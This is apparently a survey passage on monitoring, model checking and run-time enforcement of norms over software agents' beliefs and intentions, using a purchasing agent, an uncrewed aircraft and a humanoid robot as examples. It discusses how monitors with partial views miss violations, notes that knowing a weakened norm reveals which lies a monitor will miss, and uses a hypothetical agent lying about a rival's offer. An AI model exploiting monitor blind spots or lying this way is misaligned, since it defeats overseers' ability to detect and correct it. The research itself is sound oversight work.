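- **Due:** The agent should have dropped p by the next cycle. If it still intends p then, the monitor moves to Violated. If not, it returns to Clear.
- **Violated:** The monitor stays here whatever happens next.

At the end of each cycle, the logger reports to the monitor whether the purchasing agent intends to buy 500 valves from a particular seller and whether it believes the purchase is impossible.

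| Cycle | Event | Believes p impossible | Intends p | Monitor's state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The seller has stock, and the agent decides to buy | No | Yes | Clear | Inconclusive |
| 2 | The seller reports that the stock is gone | Yes | Yes | Due | Inconclusive |
| 3 | The agent drops its plan | Yes | No | Clear | Inconclusive |
| 4 | New stock arrives, and the agent decides to buy again | No | Yes | Clear | Inconclusive |
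| 5 | The seller goes out of business | Yes | Yes | Due | Inconclusive |
| 6 | The agent keeps its plan | Yes | Yes | Violated | Violated |

The agent complies the first time it receives bad news and breaks the norm the second time. Dropping the plan in cycle 7 would not change the verdict. The monitor's current state contains everything about the past that matters for this norm, so the monitor does not need to store the trace.

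The verdicts are those of Bulling and colleagues, with compliance renamed "satisfied" and indifference renamed "inconclusive", but this monitor has no access to future cycles. After six cycles, it cannot rule out any run that begins with those same six, and every such run breaks the norm.

The verdict in cycle 3 is inconclusive, even though the agent has just done what the norm requires, because the agent might still break the norm in a later cycle. A monitor for this norm can never return "satisfied" while the agent might form more intentions. It could if the norm had an end, for example if it applied only until the firm closed the order. If that happened in cycle 4, with the monitor in Clear, nothing later could break the norm.

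Working through a trace by hand can also show that a formula does not quite match what its author meant. Suppose that in cycle 3 the seller had apologised for a mistake and confirmed that the valves were in stock after all. The agent would have had good reason to keep its plan, but the formula would still have required it to drop it. To avoid this, a designer can replace ¬Int p with (¬Int p ∨ ¬Bel ¬Poss p), so that the agent may either drop the intention or stop believing that p is impossible.

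### Norms that no finite run can break

For some norms, the monitor's verdict stays inconclusive for as long as the agent runs. One example is "every intention is eventually acted on", written as □(Int p → ◇Acts p), where Acts p means that the agent takes a step towards p. If the purchasing agent has gone a million cycles intending to buy valves and done nothing about it, the monitor still can't report a violation, because the agent could place an order in the next cycle. The monitor can't report "satisfied" either, because an agent that has acted on every intention so far may neglect the next one.

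Setting a deadline solves the problem. If ◇≤3 means "now or within the next three cycles", the norm becomes

□(Int p → ◇≤3(Acts p ∨ ¬Int p))

This version also lets the agent drop the intention, since otherwise an agent that sensibly gave up would violate the norm. The monitor now needs a counter. If the agent forms the intention in cycle 1 and neither acts on it nor drops it by the end of cycle 4, the monitor reports a violation. But this is a different norm, because an agent that places its order in cycle 5 violates it but complies with the original. The designer has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

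A deadline can also be an event. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, study norms with three parts: a condition that triggers the norm, something the agent must or must not bring about, and a deadline. For example, once the purchasing agent intends to accept a quoted price, it must send its order before the quotation expires. The monitor needs only one yes-or-no variable, which records whether an obligation is outstanding, so its memory use stays constant. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace. However, if the quotation never expires, the agent can delay forever without breaking the norm.

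Software testers often use the end of the run as the deadline. In an example test from Koeman and his co-authors, a block-moving robot that has the goal of holding a block and believes it is next to that block must eventually pick it up. The test fails if the robot has not done so when the program stops. This works well in a laboratory, where runs are short, but is less useful for an agent that a firm intends to run for years.

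### The cost of building a monitor

A three-state monitor is easy to write by hand, but monitors that software generates from arbitrary temporal formulas can be very large. Dastani and colleagues report that a monitor's size can grow exponentially with the formulas and the number of different events. This happens because the monitor needs a separate state for each combination of facts it might have to store. Suppose an agent must answer every request exactly ten cycles after receiving it. The monitor has to record whether a request arrived in each of the last ten cycles, which takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. A delay of twenty cycles takes more than a million.

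Combining norms has the same effect. Twenty copies of the monitor above, one for each of twenty intentions, have 60 states in total. A single machine that tracked all twenty would need more than a million states just for the combinations of Clear and Due. Separate monitors are much smaller, but they can be slower to detect that two norms conflict. If one norm requires the agent to send an order in the next cycle and another forbids it, a combined monitor can report at once that a violation is inevitable, while separate monitors can't report a violation until the agent breaks one of the norms.

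Most of the heavy computation is in building the machine. Running it only requires looking up the next state in a table, which is fast if the table fits in memory. One way to avoid building the whole machine in advance is progression, which Dastani and colleagues describe. After each cycle, the monitor rewrites the formula to state what the rest of the run must satisfy. After cycle 2 of the example, it would hold the formula "¬Int p now, and the original norm from now on". This moves the work from design time to run time, and the formula may grow as the run goes on.

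Another option is to restrict the language used to write norms. Alechina and her co-authors allow only norms with a trigger and a deadline, and Costantini forbids nested temporal operators. Costantini estimates that the time for a round of checks then grows in proportion to the number of norms, but still advises designers to keep that number low.

These estimates leave out the time needed to determine what the agent believes. In the worked example, the logger recorded whether the agent believed p impossible. If the belief store instead contains "the seller has closed" and a rule that closed firms sell nothing, the monitor has to derive the impossibility itself. In a large store with many rules, this can take much longer than updating the machine.

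### Debuggers and agents that check themselves

Most existing tools for checking mental states are meant for programmers looking for mistakes. Dastani and Meyer describe a debugger for BDI programs that has its own language for statements about an agent's mental states and how they change over time. A developer might write, for example, that the agent never has the goal of buying valves while believing that the warehouse is full. The debugger then checks whether a particular run has this property. A developer can also set a tool for inspecting the agent to start as soon as such a statement becomes true.

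When a check returns "violated", a recording of the run can help the developer find out why. The debugger by Koeman and his co-authors displays a run as a table, with a row for each kind of belief, goal or action and a column for each step. In their example, the robot failed the test because it never picked up the block. The developer searched the recording for the moment when the robot had the goal and believed it was next to the block, then stepped through the code from there. The cause was that some decision rules were in the wrong order. With Ahlbrecht's debugger, the developer instead answers questions that narrow down where the error is.

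Costantini's agents, written in a logic-based language called DALI, carry out their own checks after deployment. Their designer gives them rules that begin with operators such as "always", "never" or "eventually", and each rule can specify a time interval and how often to check. The rules can refer to the agent's own goals and plans as well as to outside events. One rule implements a version of single-minded commitment by making the agent periodically retry any goal that it has not achieved but still considers possible and has time for. Another makes the agent drop any goal picked up from its surroundings that conflicts with its designer's intentions or its user's interests.

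A rule can also list events that suspend it. For example, a robot's battery should last six hours after charging, unless the robot has had to do exceptional work such as mopping up after a burst pipe. If the battery runs low sooner than that in normal use, the rule is violated and the robot alerts its user to a possible fault, but after exceptional work the robot just recharges.

Checking only at intervals saves time but can miss violations. Costantini gives the example of a resource that falls below its permitted minimum and recovers before the next check, and suggests checking more often or setting a higher minimum. Violations of norms about the order of mental states are even easier to miss. Suppose the monitor in the worked example checked only cycles 3 and 6. In cycle 3 the agent does not intend p, so the monitor is in Clear. In cycle 6 the agent intends p and believes it impossible,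 which looks like the start of a problem, so the monitor moves to Due and reports no violation, although the agent has just committed one.

There is less evidence about the overhead of self-checking than about the overhead of logging. Costantini tested an agent that managed a queue and had to keep duplicate requests out of it. The DALI version was slightly slower than a plain Prolog version for short queues but became faster as the queue grew, up to 500 items. Both versions enforced the rule against duplicates, so the comparison does not show how much the check slowed the agent. The experiment also did not test rules about the agent's goals or beliefs.

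Self-checking also relies on the agent to report its own state correctly. In DALI, programmers currently have to write the code that determines whether the agent has a goal and whether it has achieved it. If that code wrongly marks a goal as achieved, the commitment rule will not detect that the agent has abandoned it. A logger inside the interpreter, like the one for GOAL, avoids this problem because it records changes as the interpreter makes them.

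### When the monitor sees only part of the state

A monitor that can look inside an agent may still not see everything, because the log may have gaps or the agent's owner may keep some beliefs confidential. Observation also takes resources. Criado (2018), in *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, notes that research on monitoring often assumes that observation takes none or that monitors have unlimited resources.

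Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout distinguish monitors that give incomplete information from monitors that give wrong information. For an actual run r, a monitor returns m(r), the set of runs that might have taken place. An ideal monitor, as before, returns only r. A correct monitor always includes r in m(r) but may include other runs too. A monitor is broken if m(r) is empty for at least one run, which means its observations of that run fit no possible run.

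Dastani and colleagues call monitors that go wrong in these ways "faulty". Suppose that the log in the worked example fails to record that the agent dropped its plan in cycle 3. A monitor that relies on the log will wrongly report a violation, because the log implies that the agent still intends p. This monitor is not correct. If it allowed for a missing entry in cycle 3, it would keep both possibilities in m(r) and give no verdict on that cycle. Incomplete information therefore leads to false reports of violations only if the monitor treats it as complete. When a monitor is broken, m(r) is empty. Because m(r) contains no runs, it is vacuously true that every run in it breaks the norm and that every run in it complies, so by the definitions the monitor returns both verdicts at once. In practice, a log that matches no possible run is a sign that the logger needs repair.

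Bulling and his co-authors prove that no monitor built from temporal formulas in their framework reports a violation that didn't occur. Such a monitor may still miss violations. Deciding whether a given monitor, or some combination of the available monitors, would catch every violation is PSPACE-complete. Both problems can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

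If the monitor cannot always tell whether an agent has broken a norm, the designer can change the norm. Alechina and her co-authors use the example of a speed limit of 60 miles per hour and a camera that can only tell whether a car is going faster than 70. They weaken the norm to forbid only driving faster than 70, which the camera can check. Drivers going between 60 and 70 escape punishment, but nobody is punished unfairly.

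Their general method starts from the list of yes-or-no questions that the monitor can answer. For each condition φ in the norm, it constructs two substitutes from those questions:

- φ⁻ is the broadest condition that guarantees φ.
- φ⁺ is the narrowest condition that φ guarantees.

A prohibition on φ becomes a prohibition on φ⁻, so the monitor reports an agent only when it is certain that φ holds. An obligation to bring about φ becomes an obligation to bring about φ⁺, which is easier to fulfil. The method adjusts triggers and deadlines similarly. The authors prove that the resulting norm is optimal, meaning that no other norm the monitor can decide misses fewer violations without risking false accusations. Computing this norm can take exponential time, and they show that the problem is hard, so a much faster general method is unlikely.

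The method also works for mental states. Suppose a purchasing agent's owner lets the monitor read the agent's messages but, for confidentiality, reveals only one thing about its beliefs, whether the lowest rival offer in its store is above 100. The norm forbids the agent to claim a rival offer of 90 that it does not believe exists. The best substitute forbids the agent to make this claim while the lowest offer in its store is above 100. The monitor then catches the lie in run B, where the lowest offer is 104, and never accuses the honest agent in run A, but it would miss the lie if the lowest offer were 95.

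Alechina and her co-authors argue that agents need to know which norms are really in force to decide rationally whether to comply. But an agent that knows the weaker substitute norm also knows which lies the monitor will miss. This is harmless if the agent wants to comply, but it helps other agents evade detection. In some settings, the original norm cannot be replaced at all. Criado and Such (2015) point out in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* that an online marketplace cannot rewrite trading law to suit what it can observe.

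Criado and Such leave both the norm and the monitor's view unchanged, and infer the actions that the monitor did not observe. In their example, three robots move between six offices, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. No robot may enter an office that another robot occupies. At the start, robot 1 is in office a, robot 2 in d and robot 3 in e. The cameras record robot 1 moving from a to b and, in the next step, robot 3 leaving a. Robot 3 must therefore have broken the norm by moving from e to a in the first step, while robot 1 was still there. Robot 2 could only have gone to a or e, which were both occupied, so the monitor can infer that it also broke the norm, even though its destination is unknown.

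They tested two versions of this reasoning. One searches every combination of actions that fits the observations, which takes exponential time. The other checks each unobserved robot's possible moves separately, and its running time grows only with the square of the number of robots. With cameras on 40% of the corridors in small simulated buildings, a monitor without reconstruction detected 32% of violations. The full search detected 68%. The faster method detected 67%, plus another 5% where it established that a robot had broken the norm but not how. The full search had a larger advantage in randomly generated scenarios with several norms and more complicated actions, where it detected 18% more on average than the faster method.

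The method requires a complete description of each action's preconditions and effects, and it assumes that only the agents' actions change the world. A BDI program contains similar information about the agent's reasoning, because each plan lists the beliefs the agent must have before selecting it. If the purchasing agent's only plan for accepting a price requires the belief that the price is within budget, a monitor that detects the agent running this plan can infer the belief without reading the belief store. The inference fails for the claim about the rival's offer, because the haggling plan calls for a low figure whatever the agent believes.

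## Proving in advance that an agent's decisions comply

A run-time monitor can catch the purchasing agent's lie about a rival's offer only in a run where the agent tells that lie. If the agent is a BDI program, its developers can use model checking to look for the lie before deployment. A model checker takes a program, a list of the inputs it might receive, and a property written as a temporal formula, and explores every state the program can reach. If the property holds throughout, this proves that no run on those inputs violates it. Otherwise, the checker outputs a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property.

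Suppose the property to be checked is the sincerity norm, and the purchasing agent may receive a rival offer of 90, one of 104, or none before it haggles. The checker runs the program until it needs input, supplies the offer of 90 and lets it continue. When that run ends, or reaches a state the checker has already examined, the checker goes back to the last input and supplies 104 instead. On this branch the haggling plan still calls for a low figure, so the agent claims an offer of 90 that it doesn't believe exists. This counterexample is run B. The developers might then change the plan so that it applies only if the agent believes the claim. If all three branches comply when they repeat the check, the firm knows that the agent will never tell this lie, provided the list of inputs was complete.

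### How a checker reads an agent's beliefs

Many model checkers work on a simplified model of a program, which may differ from the program itself. Program model checking avoids this problem by running the real code. Java PathFinder does this for Java programs, and Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends it to agents. However, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) note in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that checking programs directly is typically much slower than checking models of them.

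Dennis and Farwer's *Gwendolen* describes a BDI language designed for such checks. A Gwendolen program lists the agent's initial beliefs, its goals and its plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and a series of steps.

Ordinary model checkers have no built-in way to represent beliefs, so researchers used to spend a lot of time encoding an agent's beliefs and goals in terms the checker supported. Gwendolen's interpreter uses a shared library of Java classes for beliefs, goals and intentions, which AJPF can query directly. In any state, the agent believes p if p matches an entry in its belief store, and it has a goal if that goal appears in one of its intentions. A property can therefore combine "always" or "eventually" with "the agent believes" or "the agent intends".

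The interpreter uses the same test to decide whether a plan's condition holds, so the entries that AJPF counts as beliefs are the ones that govern the agent's choice of plan.

Checking happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow the agent down as a logger does. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends AJPF and Gwendolen partly for this reason. It suggests checking, for example, that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its destination.

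### An aircraft that picks the least bad plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, used model checking to study how an agent chooses when every option may break a norm. Their agent controls an uncrewed aircraft and is written in Ethan, an extension of Gwendolen that lets a designer rank ethical principles. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* repeats that study's definitions. The formula Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow ¬φ. An ethical policy is a finite set of such principles, ranked by how bad it is to violate each one, and two principles may share a rank.

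*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a prototype in more detail. It ranks harms from least to most serious as damage to property, damage to the aircraft, harm to animals and harm to people. Whether an action is risky depends on the situation. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone if the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The designer therefore writes a more specific ranked list of concerns for each phase of flight.

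The agent consults these lists only if it has no plan for its situation or has tried its plans without success. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, explain that the design assumes the agent's ordinary plans are ethical because testing or verification has already covered them. For the aircraft, these plans obey the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. When the agent needs a new plan, it sends its goal and the relevant concerns to a separate planner, which returns plans labelled with the concerns each might violate.

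The agent compares two plans by the most serious concern each might violate, and prefers the plan for which that concern is less serious. If the plans tie, it prefers the one with fewer violations at that rank, and if they still tie, it compares them at the next rank down. The earlier paper applies this rule to three scenarios, based on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the table, a higher number means a more serious concern.

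| Scenario | Options and the concerns they may violate | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail while lining up for take-off | Left: own aircraft (1), runway lights (2). Right: own aircraft (1), people (3). Straight on: manned aircraft (4) | Left |
| Another aircraft approaches head on, and turning right has not worked | Turn left: turn-right rule (2). Return to base: other aircraft (4). Emergency landing: 500-foot rule (2), objects on the ground (3), other aircraft (4) | Left, then return to base if that fails |
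| Fuel runs low with no safe landing site | Field with power lines: own aircraft (1), 500-foot rule (2), objects on the ground (3), infrastructure (4). Field with people: 500-foot rule (2), people (5). Empty road: 500-foot rule (2), infrastructure (4) | Road |

Under this rule, no number of minor violations can outweigh a single more serious one. The rule also ignores how severe or how likely a violation is, so a slight risk of hitting a person counts as much as near certainty. Still, it gives the agent a way to choose when none of its options is fully acceptable. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) contrasts this rule with the more common approach of classifying each choice as either ethical or unethical.

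The earlier paper reports proofs for the scenario with the approaching aircraft. The checker let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, so it covered every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. For each of the four concerns, it proved that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan violates that concern, the agent also believes that every plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

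These properties don't quite prove that the agent always picks the least bad plan. If the left turn failed and the agent chose the emergency landing over returning to base, it would still satisfy all four, because both plans risk hitting another aircraft. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can prove the stronger claim. They also had to give the agent extra beliefs, such as which plans it had already tried, so that the checker could read them. They considered this undesirable because the added beliefs could change what the agent does.

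In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis describes three searches in the 2016 study. One tested the selection rule itself by using plans without content and trying every combination of violated concerns. Another fixed the consequences of each plan but varied which plans the aircraft could choose from. The third varied whether the plans succeeded, as in the earlier paper.

### A robot that simulates before it chooses

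In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to a physical robot. They added an ethical layer between the part of the robot's controller that proposes tasks and the part that carries them out. The layer simulates each task to predict where the robot and any nearby human will end up. A BDI program then compares the predictions and picks a task. If every proposed task would let the human come too close to danger, the program asks a planner for alternatives. The robot can therefore step in to prevent harm, as well as avoid causing it. A recorder logs the program's beliefs, comparisons and choices.

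The researchers used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the code of ethics because the laws are simple and well known, not because they think robots should follow them. The program compares tasks first by how safe they keep the human, then, if they tie, by how well they follow the robot's orders, and, if they still tie, by how safe they keep the robot. Small differences in distance don't matter if both tasks keep the human far enough from danger.

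An earlier version of the robot combined all these factors into a single score. The researchers abandoned the score because it made decisions hard to understand, and because arbitrary numbers can create an infinite number of states for a model checker to explore. With comparisons, the checker has only three cases to check for each factor and pair of tasks: the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is.

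Bremner and colleagues tested the design with two small humanoid robots, one of which played the human, in an arena containing a safe object and a dangerous one. When the ethical robot's own goal was to reach the dangerous object, it went to the safe one instead, but it approached the dangerous object when the "human" ordered it to. When the "human" walked towards danger, the ethical robot intercepted it, even if this meant delaying an order. They report one representative trial of each experiment.

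They then used AJPF to prove a property for each law, comparing a chosen task with an alternative:

- **Human safety:** the alternative is not better for the human.
- **Obedience:** if the alternative would follow the robot's orders better, the chosen task is better for the human.
- **Self-protection:** if the alternative would be safer for the robot, the chosen task is better for the human or follows the orders better.

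The checks on the aircraft ran the agent's own code, but these used a translation of it. The robot's program is in Python, and a tool automatically translates it into a form AJPF can read, so the proofs apply to the robot only if the translation is accurate. They also cover only the program that compares tasks, not the simulation that supplies its predictions.

### Checking whether agents are sincere

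In *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006) applied model checking to the rules of agent communication languages, such as the disputed requirement that a sender believe what it says. Their programming language, MABLE, resembles C but gives each agent beliefs, desires and intentions, including beliefs about what other agents believe or intend. A compiler translates the program and the properties to be proved into input for SPIN, an existing model checker.

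In MABLE, a separate file defines each message type by a condition for sending it and an effect on the receiver. A programmer can regiment sincerity by making belief in the content a condition for "inform". The purchasing agent then has to wait until it believes that a rival has offered 90 before it can send that claim. The programmer can instead remove the condition and ask the checker to prove that the agent never sends the claim without believing it. Because the definitions are separate from the program, a designer can test the same agents under several versions of "inform".

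One of the paper's two case studies checks whether agents conform to the definitions of a communication language. Wooldridge and colleagues believed it was the first use of model checking for this problem.

MABLE also lets beliefs go out of date. An agent learns the value of a global variable only when it observes the variable, and another agent may change the value afterwards. An agent that repeats an outdated value is still sincere, so a check for sincerity has to compare the agent's claims with its beliefs, not with the current facts.

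The language cannot take input from the outside world while a program runs, so the programmer has to model the world as another agent in the system. A proof of sincerity therefore holds only if sellers and rivals behave as modelled.

### Right decisions and right outcomes

All these proofs concern what an agent decides given what it believes. In its method paper, Dennis and colleagues describe this as replacing one formula with another:

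- □¬bad: nothing bad ever happens.
- □Bel ¬bad: the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening.

A proof that the agent chooses the plan it believes is least bad does not guarantee that the plan is actually the least bad. If the aircraft's sensors fail to detect a plane on the left, the agent may turn into it, and the proof still holds because it only covers how the agent chooses given its beliefs.

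The researchers accept this limit because a proof about outcomes would require a model of the weather, other pilots and everything else that might matter, and the assumptions in such a model are hard to find and question. They would rather prove something about the agent alone and state any assumptions about the world separately. Engineers can already test the sensors and controls, which aircraft with human pilots also use. The agent replaces the pilot, so the new question is whether it makes the decision a pilot should make with the same information. Bremner and colleagues write that nobody can show that an agent in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but a proof can show that its actions are "taken for the right reasons".

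A proof about an agent's decisions covers some norms more fully than others. Sincerity depends only on whether the agent believes what it says, so a proof about its beliefs and messages covers the whole norm. A norm against collisions also depends on what happens in the world, so a proof about decisions covers only part of it. An exhaustive check does, however, give better evidence of the agent's reasons than a log. A log shows only that the agent chose an acceptable plan on one occasion, perhaps by luck, whereas checking every combination of concerns can show that the choice changes when the concerns do.

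A proof that an agent follows its policy also doesn't show that the policy is right. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes the aircraft agent as selecting the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy". The code printed in the earlier paper for the brake failure lists the ranks in reverse, making a collision with a manned aircraft the least serious concern. This is probably a slip, but an agent that used those ranks would carry straight on towards the manned aircraft and still pass a check that it followed its ranking. To find the error, someone would have to write a separate property, such as "never risk hitting a manned aircraft if another route is open".

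*Specifying Agent Ethics* describes a subtler error in a smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect. The house was supposed to evacuate people in a fire, which at night required turning on the lights so that they could see the way out. The designers had given the lights a small negative value because they use electricity. The doctrine forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one, so the house would not turn on the lights. It was applying the doctrine correctly as written, but the designers had not noticed the problem. The paper therefore recommends checking both that the program follows its ethical theory and that it does the right thing in particular situations, such as always evacuating people in a fire. The system's builders couldn't agree on a solution, though the paper leans towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of turning on the lights.

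### Too many states and a model of the world

The number of states grows quickly as an agent's options increase. When the robot had two tasks to choose from, each proof covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute. With three tasks, the researchers stopped the checker after a week. Much of the difference comes from the way combinations multiply. Three factors with three possible results each give 3³, or 27, combinations for one pair of tasks. Three tasks make three pairs and 27³, or 19,683, combinations, while five tasks make ten pairs and more than 200 trillion combinations.

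Bremner and colleagues argue that checking three tasks is enough because the planner adds three when it has to protect the human. But in the experiments where the planner added three tasks, the robot compared them with the two original proposals, for a total of five.

Many of the combinations were impossible. For example, the checker could report that task 1 is safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. No task is then best, so the robot does nothing. This matters because a robot that never chose a task would satisfy all three properties based on Asimov's laws. When the researchers tried to prove that the robot eventually chooses a task, the checker quickly found a circular counterexample like this one.

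They then added the assumption that comparisons are never circular. This let the checker prove all the properties for three tasks, but each of the three based on Asimov's laws required 1,708,076 states and between 64 and 76 hours. The assumption is reasonable for distances, and the researchers prove it informally. In general, letting the checker try every input leads to false alarms and enormous searches, but if some inputs are ruled out, the proof holds only when the world behaves as assumed. A run-time monitor can help by checking for violations of the assumptions and warning when the proof no longer applies.

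An inaccurate model can also give misleading results. In an earlier study of a similar robot, researchers represented its surroundings as a grid of 25 squares, and the probabilities they calculated were very different from those in experiments with the real robot.

### Why the method does not carry over to language models

Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, argue that agents built on language models lack the explicit beliefs and intentions, and the mathematically defined rules for changing them, that these proofs rely on. Even if such an agent has followed a rule throughout a conversation, nothing guarantees that it will do so in the next turn.

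A language model also has too many possible inputs to check them all. A checker can list the facts that a small BDI program's plans depend on and try every combination. But a language model's input is text, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of just ten words.

Nieves and colleagues propose checking the dialogue instead. A verifier questions the model, or observes its conversation with a person, and translates each assertion into a logical rule. It then looks for contradictions among these rules, the rules of the conversation and the required properties. For example, if the model asserts that p supports q and later that q supports r, it has violated a requirement that r never follow from p. This can expose inconsistency, but a model that lies consistently would pass. Nieves and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually explore all the ways a dialogue could continue,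 but say that reliably translating a model's free text into logic is still an open problem.

The aircraft study suggests a more limited use of proof. Dennis and Fisher point out that planning and learning systems are hard to verify, and their proof covers only the program that chooses between plans, not the planner. A language model could replace the planner without affecting the proof, but something would still have to label each plan correctly with the concerns it might violate. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the plans and labels by hand for each scenario.

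## Building norms into the decision procedure

A run-time monitor reports a violation after the agent has committed it, and proving compliance before deployment is feasible only for programs small enough to search. Another approach is to give the agent an internal guard, which checks each proposed step against a norm and then allows, changes or blocks it. Whether a guard can regiment a norm, meaning make violations impossible, depends on the norm, what the guard can observe, and how it can respond.

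### What a halting guard can enforce

Much of the theory comes from computer security, where an operating system has to run programs that its owner does not trust. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied a simple guard that watches a program's steps and halts the program if the next step would break a rule. Schneider proved that such a guard can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. If P is the set of runs that comply, P is a safety property when every run σ outside it has a finite beginning σ[..i] that no continuation τ can put right:

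σ ∉ P → ∃i ∀τ (σ[..i]τ ∉ P)

A halting guard has only the run so far and no information about what the program will do later. If the run would break the rule by ending now, the guard has to step in rather than wait for a later step that would put things right, because the program might end there. It also has to act after a finite number of steps. It therefore can't enforce a rule that a program may break for a while and then satisfy, or a rule that only an endless run can break.

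In one of Schneider's examples, a program must not send messages after reading a file. The guard needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. In another example, a customer who pays must receive a service. Once the customer has paid, the guard can block everything except providing the service, but it can't guarantee the service, because the seller's program might stop. Such a guard also can't enforce the norm that every intention is eventually acted on, for which a monitor never reaches a verdict.

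A guard that can only halt the agent also cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose the purchasing agent must answer every quotation within an hour. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the agent doesn't prevent the deadline from passing. If the rule instead allows ten deliberation cycles, the guard can enforce it by halting the agent before the tenth, although the seller still gets no answer. Basin et al. (2012) account for this difference by distinguishing actions that a guard can prevent from those it can only observe.

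### Holding steps back

Many real guards can do more than halt a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, model them as edit automata, which can suppress a step the program attempts or insert one it didn't attempt. In their framework, a guard must be sound, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it doesn't change the behaviour of a run that already complies. A guard that blocks everything is sound for any prohibition but not transparent.

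An edit automaton can hold steps back until they form an acceptable sequence. Suppose the firm requires the purchasing agent to follow every order with an entry in an audit log. A halting guard can't enforce this, because the order has to come before its entry. An edit automaton can hold the order while letting the agent proceed as if it had been sent, and release both the order and the entry only when the agent writes the entry.

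Ligatti and his co-authors prove that this method works for renewal properties, provided that a program can check whether a finite run complies and that doing nothing complies. A rule is a renewal property if an endless run complies exactly when the run so far complies at infinitely many points. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so is the audit rule, but "every order is eventually paid for" is not. If the agent orders A, orders B, pays for A, orders C, pays for B and so on, it eventually pays for everything, but there is always an unpaid order. A guard that waited until every order was paid for would therefore hold everything back forever.

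The method also assumes that the guard can simulate a step without carrying it out. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this fails for email when the program needs a reply before it can continue, since the guard can't get a reply without sending the message. The guard may also be unable to insert a step that requires a secret key. Most of what the purchasing agent does in a negotiation depends on replies, so its guard has to decide about each message before the outcome of the conversation is clear.

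### What access to the inside adds

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) explains that a guard can fail because it can't observe the events that matter or because it lacks the computing power to use what it observes. In the first case, no other guard with the same view will do better. This is why a filter on the purchasing agent's messages can't block its lie about a rival's offer without also blocking an honest claim.

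In Schneider's theory, a run can be a sequence of actions, internal states, or both. If the guard's record includes the agent's beliefs, the norm against lying becomes a safety property, so even a guard that can only halt the agent can enforce it.

Access to an agent's intentions can also let a guard intervene in time. Hamlen and his co-authors describe a service that lends a resource to programs and can't take it back. A program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program, and then the first program uses it again. By the time a guard detects this, both programs have the resource. To block the false announcement, the guard would have to determine whether the program will ever use the resource again, which no general method can do.

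The purchasing agent could cause similar trouble by promising a seller that it won't order from anyone else this month. If the agent already intends to order from a rival, a guard that reads its intentions can block the promise before the seller relies on it. But the guard can't rule out that the agent will promise sincerely and change its mind a week later.

A designer with access to the program can also rewrite it before it runs. Hamlen and his co-authors require a rewriting procedure R to meet two conditions for every program M:

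- R(M) complies with the rule.
- If M already complied, R(M) behaves equivalently to M.

Rewriting a program can enforce some rules that no run-time guard can. In one example, a folder contains a secret file, and a program complies only if it behaves exactly as it would if the file weren't there. A guard watching the program run would have to compare that run with one that never took place. Running a second copy without the file doesn't solve the problem, because two equivalent runs need not match step for step, and the guard might have to wait indefinitely for one to catch up. A rewriter can instead edit the program so that every list of the folder's contents leaves out the secret file, without determining whether the original program would have broken the rule.

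The same approach works for norms about what an agent may reason from. Suppose someone accidentally sends the purchasing agent a rival buyer's confidential bid, and the firm forbids the agent to let the bid influence its own offer. Even a complete log of the agent's beliefs may not show whether the bid made a difference, because that depends on what the agent would have offered without it. The designer can prevent the bid from influencing the offer by changing the belief-update procedure so that such a bid never enters the belief store, provided its contents can't reach the agent another way, such as through a colleague's message that quotes it.

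Rewriting programs also has limits. Hamlen and colleagues prove that no procedure can make every program halt on at least one input without altering the programs that already do.

### Where to put the guard

Designers can place a guard at four points in the deliberation cycle, and a norm that is easy to enforce at one point may be impossible to enforce at another.

| Stage | What a guard can prevent | What it can't prevent |
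|---|---|---|
| Belief update | Use of forbidden information, beliefs without a proper source | Misreporting or misuse of permitted beliefs |
| Option generation | Consideration of forbidden goals and plans | Violations that depend on details settled later |
| Plan selection | Intentions that conflict with beliefs or with each other | Violations caused by changes after the choice |
| Action | Forbidden messages, payments and other acts | Forbidden thoughts and intentions that came before, or a failure to act |

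A guard on actions has the most precise information. The agent may select its haggling plan before settling on a figure, in which case a guard at plan selection can't tell whether the plan will involve a lie. By the action stage, the message contains the figure 90, and the guard can compare it with the belief store. But if the norm forbids even considering a bribe, a guard on actions is too late, because it can stop the payment only after the agent has considered and chosen it.

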